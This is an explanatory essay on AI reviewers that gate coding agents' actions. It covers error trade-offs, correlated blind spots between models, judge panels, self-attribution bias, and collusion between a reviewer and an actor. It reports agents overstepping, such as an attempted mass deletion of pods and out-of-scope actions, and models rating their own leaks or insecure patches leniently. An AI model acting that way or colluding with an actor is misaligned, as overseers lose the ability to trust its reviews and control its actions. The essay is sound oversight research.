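Even careful people can undercount *L*, because they feel a wrong block at once, while the loss from a wrong approval often comes later or falls on someone else. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If it had approved them, much of the loss would presumably have fallen on people outside the session.

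*C* varies too. Anthropic says a false block results in a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way to continue. If a block instead stalled an overnight job until morning, *C* might be ten times as high, and the right threshold would be 4.8%. Helping the agent recover from a denial therefore keeps *C* low enough to justify a strict gate.

### What auto mode's second stage gains and loses

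Developers of these gates mostly set the threshold with written instructions. In auto mode, for example, an instruction makes the quick first stage more likely to block actions. A second stage then reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full two-stage review.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
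| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can only turn a no into a yes. By these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. It clearly distinguishes the two, but it more than doubled the miss rate on overeager actions. That increase comes from only about five of the 52 cases, but the miss rate also rose on the much larger synthetic set.

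Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on *L* and on how rare bad actions are. With 10,000 actions again, 50 of them bad, the second stage prevents about 806 false blocks and lets through about five more bad actions, or one for every 155 false blocks avoided. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrong approval causes less than 155 times as much loss as a wrong block. At 200 times, the first stage alone would cause slightly less loss. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were bad, the second stage would be worthwhile up to a ratio of nearly 780. Anthropic publishes neither the share of bad actions nor the loss it assumes, so an outsider can't tell whether it chose the right threshold.

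### OpenAI's rule for a worthwhile comment

OpenAI's code reviewer has a threshold too. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making when the chance that it is correct exceeds (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*), where *S* is the loss avoided by catching the bug, *V* is the effort of checking the comment and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. If *V* and *F* are both 1 and *S* is 20, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 10% sure. If the developer counts only a tenth of *S*, that threshold rises to 67%. The formula doesn't favour silence when its inputs are right, but the developer reading the comment bears *V* and *F*, while *S* is a guess about a bug that may never be noticed.

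OpenAI favors precision over recall by default, but users can change the balance with written instructions. OpenAI tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

OpenAI has the opposite priority for the automatic checks it uses while training its coding models. It wants these to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are oversensitive, partly because they often have extra information about the task and partly because no developer has to read their false alarms. This suggests that the lean toward yes in OpenAI's code reviewer is largely a choice, made to save developers' time.

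### Do models lean toward yes on their own?

A gate can approve a conversation even when its model has recorded a problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a gate that used a second model to score a food-ordering agent's conversations. The scoring model recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them. Most of the model's notes were about the step where a customer confirms an order. The scoring form had boxes only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so nearly all of those notes went under "brand voice". The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so neither a low score nor a better scoring model would have changed the result.

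Some models lean toward yes in their own judgements. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, reported an early case in which models marking trivia answers tended to be lenient. The best-known measurement comes from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*. They had models write feedback on 366 incorrect student programs, then asked 14 models whether each piece was valid. Most of the judges correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern that Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias.

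Overall accuracy hides this bias because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with those rates would be right about 91% of the time while missing three quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. The prompt told the judges that a teaching assistant had written the feedback, which may have made them more likely to defer to it.

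Tests on 2026 models found the opposite tendency, toward rejection, at least for short programs with written requirements. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge 1,036 Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well raised rejections of programs labelled correct to 16.0%. Many of these rejected programs had real defects, and with corrected labels the rejection rates fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and a fix. OpenAI's Codex agent, which could run the code, accepted none of 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of 143 labelled correct.

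Models reviewing hardware code also lean toward no. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of chip-design modules, one correct and one buggy, with a specification for each pair. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the rejection rate for correct ones ranged from 2% to 59%. Models sometimes rejected a module for breaking a requirement they had made up.

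These results don't fit the idea that training makes every model inclined to approve. Farrag mentions the possibility that assistants instead tend to accept the premise of a request. A model asked to find and fix a defect may then find one that isn't there. By the same logic, a model asked whether a teaching assistant's feedback is valid may assume that it is. None of these studies traced the behaviour to training, so this is only a plausible explanation.

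The written requirements may matter more. Without them, a reviewer has little basis for objecting because it can't point to a line the program violates. That would fit the drop in wrong approvals when Yang and colleagues added the limits to each request. The difficulty of the bugs also matters. Nearly all of Farrag's buggy programs failed tests, whereas the faulty Django patches that reviewers often approved had already passed some.

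Leniency is easier to find where a reviewer has no quick check to rely on:

- Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, compared seven models with expert graders on university-level mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, compared with 67.7% for the experts.
- *UDHRBench* (2026) tested models on whether responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses in every setting, but ChatGPT did not.
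- Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,962 concerns that people had raised about instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Three coding agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of them, and sometimes endorsed the text that a person had objected to. The test gives no credit for other valid concerns, so it understates how useful the agents' reviews were.

The same model can also approve actions more readily in one gate than in another. GPT-5.6 Luna, which reviews actions for Codex, approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions there and blocked 10% of the authorised ones. In the common checking procedure built by Yang and colleagues, it approved 36% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. Those actions came from all three products, but even if every wrong approval had been of a Codex action, Luna would have approved only about 61% of the out-of-scope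 Codex actions. Part of the gap may come from the information Luna received, since it wrongly approved more actions when it was also given tool outputs and details of each target. The rest probably comes from the instructions, which the developer controls.

A model's verdict can also depend on whether it reasons first. In 15 of the responses Mahmud collected, the model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict fixed all 15 and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing wrongful rejections. In the Django tests by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, every review without reasoning ended in a pass. Without reasoning, a verdict seems to follow whatever bias the model and its instructions already have, so a developer who wants quick answers should check whether that bias favors approval or rejection.

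### When careful checking stops paying

Careful review takes time and computing power, and it finds fewer faults as the actor gets better. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to one AI system that solves problems and another that audits it.

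The numbers in this example are invented. The actor gains 1 by overstepping and loses 10 if the reviewer catches it. The reviewer gains 100 from a catch, loses 1 by checking carefully, and loses another 1 to delays and false alarms if the carefully checked action was acceptable. Each cell gives the actor's payoff and then the reviewer's.

| | Reviewer checks carefully | Reviewer waves it through |
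|---|---|---|
| **Actor stays within its limits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Actor oversteps** | −9, 99 | 1, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the reviewer waves everything through, the actor gains by overstepping, which makes checking worthwhile. Once the reviewer checks everything, the actor behaves, and checking becomes a waste. The simplest inspection game typically has a mixed equilibrium, as *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes, meaning that each side varies its choice at a fixed rate. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, those rates are:

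- share of actions within limits = (value of a catch − cost of a check) / (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm)
- share of actions checked = gain from overstepping / penalty if caught

Here the actor behaves about 98% of the time (99/101) and the reviewer checks 10% of actions. If fewer than about 2% of actions are bad, careful checking loses more than it gains. At the 0.5% used earlier, the average net loss would be about 1.5 per check. If more of the harm were counted, so that a catch was worth 1,000, checking would be worthwhile as long as more than 0.2% of actions were bad.

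If the actor's penalty rises from 10 to 100, the reviewer needs to check only 1% of actions to deter the actor, but the actor still oversteps 2% of the time, because that rate depends only on the reviewer's payoffs. In this model, a developer who wants fewer bad actions has to make catching them more valuable to the reviewer or make checking easier.

A language model doesn't think about payoffs like this, and a coding agent doesn't usually learn between sessions how often a gate checks it. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" more narrowly, to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely. If developers trained a reviewer on mostly good actions and penalised it for every false alarm, it could learn to approve nearly everything. Their solution is to keep adjusting the rewards as both models change. In an experiment with a small coding model, this reduced hallucinations on programming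 problems by as much as 52%.

The game also applies to the company that pays for the reviews. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its main subscription plans for the extra computing that auto mode uses. This removes one reason for users to turn the gate off, but gives Anthropic more reason to keep each review cheap.

An inspector can avoid the problem by committing in advance to a rate of checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if the inspector can commit to its equilibrium rate, the other player obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Such a commitment is easy in software, because a developer can fix how carefully the gate reviews each kind of action and keep that setting however good the recent record looks. A fixed setting deters only an actor that responds to the risk of being caught, but it also keeps a long run of good behaviour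 from weakening the gate.

### Would a stricter gate get switched off?

Developers make the serious counterargument that a strict gate doesn't protect users who turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests push people toward Full Access mode, where Codex runs without a sandbox or approvals, or toward rules that allow far too much. For example, they found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its safeguards off. Auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than manual approval.

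Many Claude Code users also bypass prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

A lenient reviewer can stop more bad actions than a strict one if the strict one drives even a small share of users to turn review off. In auto mode, the first stage alone catches 93.4% of overeager actions, while the full review is more lenient and catches 83%. If using the first stage alone drove more than about 11% of users to run without review, the full review would stop more bad actions overall, assuming those users' agents were as risky as everyone else's.

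In a session with 26 reviewed actions, the first stage by itself would wrongly block at least one action about 90% of the time, compared with about 10% for the full review. The first stage's false blocks alone would also use up auto mode's limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 reviewed actions on average, so long sessions would bring back the prompts that people were trying to avoid.

But these usage figures are about manual prompts, which always interrupt a person. When an AI reviewer wrongly blocks an action, the agent often only has to retry, so the figures probably overstate how quickly people would turn off a reviewer that blocks too much. Neither company has published how many people do this.

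The argument for leniency is strongest when users can turn the gate off, often run into false blocks, and have no other protection. It is weaker when an organisation requires the gate or when the agent can recover from most blocks on its own. It is also a poor argument for leniency toward rare actions that could do great damage. If one reviewed action in 200 deletes something on a shared server, blocking every such deletion unless the user has named the target would add at most half a percentage point to the share of actions blocked.

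## Shared blind spots between reviewer and actor

A stricter threshold helps only with actions that the reviewer has doubts about. If the reviewer shares the actor's mistaken assumption, it has no doubts and approves the action even under a strict threshold. For example, an actor told to clean up old branches may assume that a branch nobody has changed for six months is abandoned, and try to delete it. A reviewer that makes the same assumption will approve the deletion as routine cleanup.

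The case for using a second model as a reviewer depends on it making different mistakes from the first. Two models have correlated errors when one is more likely to be wrong on cases the other gets wrong. This can happen because the models learned from similar text, because they lack the same information, or because some cases are hard for any model.

A reviewer's average miss rate therefore doesn't measure how well it protects against a particular actor. A developer needs to know how often the reviewer misses that actor's errors, because those are the bad actions it will have to catch. The two rates can differ widely. Similarly, human testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that auto mode had let through than of dangerous commands in general.

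### How correlation raises the miss rate

Take a large set of false claims, such as "this branch is abandoned". Let *p*₁ be the share that the actor would accept and *p*₂ the share that the reviewer would accept. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of false agreement, at which both accept the same false claim:

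false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second term is the increase due to correlation. The total can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong.

Suppose the actor accepts 10% of false claims and the reviewer accepts 5%. The reviewer's miss rate on the false claims the actor accepted is the share of false claims that both accept, divided by the actor's 10%.

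| Error correlation | Both wrong | Reviewer's miss rate when the actor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, but its miss rate on the actor's mistakes varies tenfold. Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations, which are averages for models from different families and for models from the same family, respectively.

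Improving the actor can raise the reviewer's miss rate. If the actor accepted only 1% of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.26, both models would be wrong on about 0.6% of claims, down from 2.2%. But the reviewer would share, and therefore miss, about 61% of the actor's remaining mistakes. The correlation might not stay the same as the actor improves, so the exact figure means little, but a developer who upgrades the actor shouldn't assume that the reviewer's old miss rate still applies.

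### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 found that models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree on right answers, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time.

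Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A different company name is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will make different mistakes from the actor.

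The researchers also marked each model's answers against the answers of another model, which acted as the judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because a right answer counted as wrong if the judge didn't know it. If a developer saves money by pairing a strong actor with a weaker reviewer, the second problem might show up as false blocks.

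Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes any two good models look alike. Their measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

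It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and factors in the probability each model gave each answer. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. If that trend continues, reviewers will share more of the actor's blind spots just as the actor's mistakes become harder for people to spot.

Judges in the same study gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate. The link between similarity and scores remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Favouritism may explain some of it, but a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is reviewing will also accept the wrong answer.

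These were mostly exam questions, and the models are now old, but forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

### Why a different model family helped so little

A reviewer from a different model family, meaning another developer's line of related models, might share fewer of the actor's blind spots. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea by having 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from five families judge the same true and false claims. The claims came from five datasets, which ranged from simple number comparisons to popular misconceptions.

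The researchers read each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no output and from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They compared model families using two kinds of probe that differ only in how they were fitted.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
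| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but it lowered false agreement by less than one percentage point with the mass-mean probe and slightly raised it with the logistic one. This was partly because two families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families still lowered false agreement by only about one point with the mass-mean probe and not at all with the logistic one. The one-point reduction was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

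The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of claims. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them even if their errors are independent. Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, so a modest drop in correlation could remove only a small part of the total.

Accuracy made a bigger difference. When the researchers used probes instead of the models' outputs, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs'. They had adjusted the outputs to match the probes' rate of yes answers. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because they fitted only the probes to labelled examples.

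Before that adjustment, false agreement between outputs was 30.2%, largely because the models answered yes too often. This tendency makes their errors overlap. If one model accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, at least 30% of false claims will get past both, however different the models are. So a developer with a lenient reviewer should fix the leniency before trying a different model.

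The result may not carry over to more accurate pairs. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, chance accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the false agreement, and correlation accounts for nearly all the rest. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove almost a quarter of the false agreements. Halving the reviewer's error rate would remove more, about a third, but the benefit of diversity is no longer negligible.

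A bigger limitation is that the models judged fixed claims and never saw each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's writing. The experiment also leaves out self-attribution bias, which could make a reviewer more lenient toward an action presented as its own.

False agreement also varied widely around the average, from 0.5% to 29% across combinations of model pair and dataset, so a developer would learn more by testing the actual pair than by checking whether the models come from different companies. That test normally requires labelled mistakes, although Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without them.

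### Does a second model find different errors?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied reviews of finished work instead of verdicts on single claims. One model, listed in Song's logs as Claude Opus 4.6, produced all 30 pieces of work, which were Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total. In the October version of the experiment, Song ran 900 review sessions using the original model and three others: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

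In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Each review took place in a fresh session, and the reviewer saw only the work, not the request or the conversation behind it.

Claude's first review found 56 of the planted errors. A second Claude review found only eight more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. But GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the planted errors and only 31% of those that Claude's first review had missed, so its average detection rate again overstated what it added. If GPT-5.4's review and Claude's first review had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both. They both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.31.

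Song says the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a more capable reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. The mixed pair did only 4.1 points better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and that difference could be due to chance.

A reviewer's capability also matters. Song scored each reviewer on F1, which combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, while Claude scored 28.6% when reviewing its own work in a fresh session. A cheap reviewer from another company may therefore be a worse choice than the actor's own model, at least when that model starts without the original conversation.

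The type of work may also matter. Claude had the highest score on code, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for the best reviewer from another company. On tutorials, all six setups with a different model beat all four with the same one. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, but they give little reason to think a different model is always the better code reviewer.

The data have serious problems, most of which Song reports openly:

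- The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them. Song excluded one run of another Claude setup because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.
- A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It compared words with descriptions in Korean, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have given Claude too little credit.
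- The headline result used one of the best available combinations of runs. Other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors, although even that was more than any pair of Claude reviews found.

The planted errors also differ from the ones that matter most at a gate. According to Song's logs, the model that produced the work planted them deliberately, so it presumably knew what was wrong, whereas a blind spot is a mistake that a model makes without recognising it. The experiment therefore offers some support for adding a capable second reviewer, but provides little evidence about how often that reviewer would share the actor's unintended mistakes.

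### What a panel of judges adds

A developer might hope to cover one reviewer's blind spots by adding several more reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth:

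effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average error correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous approval from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than approval from nine independent judges.

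The panel of judges answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, and its best judge answered 71.8% correctly. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

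Many of these questions divide people too, so the judges might be more reliable on clear violations. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Kohli also warns that the results may not carry over to code review.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent voters would have.

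A model can keep giving the same answer and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed GPT-4.1's answers to difficult science questions, each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was a positive sign of correctness in every setting Ding tested, but a weak one. In a smaller exploratory check, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

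*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on large groups. It covers 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). In a separate test of 18 models, all were wrong on the same five of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%). Voting cannot select the right answer to these problems because no model gave it. The percentages are rough because the counts are small.

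Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of the bad actions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three together could miss a quarter of the bad actions, or none. A developer who relies on a panel therefore has to measure how often all its members miss the same bad action.

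Combining different models helped when they were about equally accurate. On one set of questions, three such models scored about 2.7 percentage points higher than three answers from the best single model. On mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, weaker models outvoted the stronger one, so the majority vote was on average less accurate than the best member, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones.

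These studies mostly measured how well models answer questions, whereas a gate reviews actions and may not decide by majority vote. If any reviewer can block an action, adding a weak reviewer can't overrule a strong one's block, though the weak reviewer can wrongly block good actions. Bad actions still get through when every reviewer misses them.

### When the models lack the same information

Some shared errors occur mainly because the actor and reviewer lack the same information, not because of how developers trained them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested three reviewers from different companies. Each approved most of the out-of-scope actions it saw, and nearly all of those actions broke only unwritten limits. Neither the actor nor the reviewer had been told these limits, so swapping in another company's model would probably have changed little. Once the researchers stated the limits, the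 reviewers caught most of the same actions.

Dong's code audits suggest the same thing. Auditors from three model families all missed some of the same defective programs, and most of those programs seemed to have specifications that did not define the disputed behaviour. These shared misses may reflect incomplete specifications more than a shared weakness in the models.

Giving reviewers different evidence can be more useful than using models from different companies. In tests on payment approvals, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that reviewers reading the same evidence tended to fail together. In these tests, a rule based on counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule based on counting votes, at the same level of safety.

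For the old branches, the useful extra evidence might be a list showing who last worked on each one and whether it contains unmerged changes. A reviewer from the actor's own model family could use that list to notice that a colleague still needs a branch, which even nine models from seven families could not tell from the delete command alone.

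## Leniency and collusion: when the reviewer favours the actor

Suppose a reviewer approves a command that deletes a branch a colleague still needs. The reviewer may have missed the problem for the same reason the actor did, which is a shared error. It may have judged the command less strictly because the command was its own or came from a similar model, which is leniency. Or it may have identified the problem and approved the command anyway because approval served a goal it shared with the actor, which is collusion. The approval looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. More information about the branches can correct a shared error, but it won't stop a reviewer that has already identified the problem from approving the command.

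### How to tell the three apart

A developer can start by giving the reviewer the same delete command in a new conversation, with no sign of who proposed it. If the reviewer still approves the command, it probably has a blind spot. If it now blocks the command, something about the original setting made it more likely to approve, which points to leniency or collusion.

A developer can distinguish leniency from collusion by varying what the approval achieves. A lenient reviewer goes easy on its own work whether or not anyone gains from the approval. A colluding reviewer would be expected to approve a bad action only when that serves an aim it shares with the actor, and to review properly when it suspects a test.

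| | Verdict when authorship is hidden | Has the reviewer noticed the fault? | Does the verdict depend on a shared aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Still approves | No | No |
| Leniency | Blocks more often | Perhaps | No |
| Collusion | Blocks, unless it recognises the actor's work | Yes | Yes |

It is hard to tell whether the reviewer noticed the fault. Its written reasoning might mention the problem, and probes of its internal activity, like those Gorbett and colleagues used, might indicate that it treats a claim as false even though its answer accepts it. But a model can leave things out of its reasoning, and probes make mistakes. A colluding reviewer that recognises the actor's work without a label would also look like one with a blind spot.

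### The same action, judged as the model's own

The most direct evidence of leniency comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They use that term for a model's tendency to judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and compared three ways of asking for a rating:

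- In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appeared in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked the model to rate it.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

In the branch example, the baseline would be to paste the delete command into a new conversation and ask how risky it is. The previous-turn format would be to ask the same question of the agent that had just issued the command.

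In one experiment, the models wrote patches for real software bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, and the projects' own tests determined which patches were correct. In another, the researchers planted code comments that encouraged insecure practices, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. They also had models rate the risk of actions on a computer, such as forwarding confidential documents to an outsider.

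To measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The score was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. In other words, the judge put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated a patch in the same response. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of correct ones, which is why the judge became worse at telling them apart. (The paper names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge behind these figures in one place and GPT-5 in another.)

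In one setting where every patch was insecure, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch, so its miss rate rose fivefold. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Reversals toward leniency like this were five to ten times as common as reversals toward caution.

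Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 more reasoning before it rated insecure code did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias appeared in all ten models, but not on every task. In a side test with essays the models had not written, only three of the ten became more lenient when the conversation presented an essay as their own. The other seven became harsher, with Gemma 3 27B lowering its scores by 2.4 points out of 10. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's habit of defending a decision because they made it, but have not established its cause in models. They used short, simple conversations and models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unknown how large the effect is in a long session with a current agent.

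### Why fixed test sets hide the bias

Developers usually test a reviewer by collecting good and bad actions, labelling them, and checking whether the reviewer's judgments match the labels. This is an off-policy test, because the reviewer didn't produce the actions. In an on-policy test, the reviewer judges output it has just produced.

Testing a judge on its own actions can give very different results from testing it on fixed examples from another source. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patches into the judge's own earlier message, AUROC stayed at 0.99, as good as the baseline. The same format lowered AUROC to 0.92 when the patches were the judge's own. Across pairs of models, the bias was concentrated in cases where a model judged its own work. The models seem to respond to some sign that they really produced the action, which a fixed example from another source lacks.

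The error can also lead a developer to set the approval threshold too low. In an invented example, faulty patches in the test set get an average rating of 4 out of 10, so the developer blocks everything below 6. If the model rates its own faulty patches two or three points higher, many of them will pass, although the developer expected the gate to stop them. Off-policy tests don't always miss the bias, since the researchers also found it in some computer tasks where the model had not chosen the actions. But finding no bias on fixed examples is poor evidence that a model will review its own actions without bias.

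A fresh context largely avoids the problem. In a forum post also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, the same researchers report minimal leniency when a model judges its own patches in the baseline format, without any cue that they are its own. A developer can therefore remove this particular bias by copying the action and the relevant history into a new conversation, without needing a second company's model.

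Developers have a reason to request the review in the same conversation, since a follow-up question is simple to build and reuses the computation the model has already done on the transcript. Claude Code and Codex both send actions to a separate reviewer, so they seem to avoid this format, which is the riskiest. A team still uses it when it asks its coding agent "is this safe to merge?" at the end of a session. When the product that wrote a pull request also reviews it, the bias would depend on whether the review starts from a clean conversation.

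Starting a fresh session does not reduce shared errors, which is why a second Claude review added so little in Song's experiment even though every session was fresh.

### Does it matter whose name is on the work?

In tests by Khullar and colleagues, telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Ratings of the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patches to the model itself, another model or nobody.

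Anthropic tests for this kind of favouritism because it often uses Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes the test. Each model graded synthetic transcripts of an agent at work, some of which included an unacceptable action such as misleading the user or escalating the agent's own permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the transcript was attributed to Claude, especially after a reminder that it was Claude itself. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was under 0.1 and not significantly different from zero.

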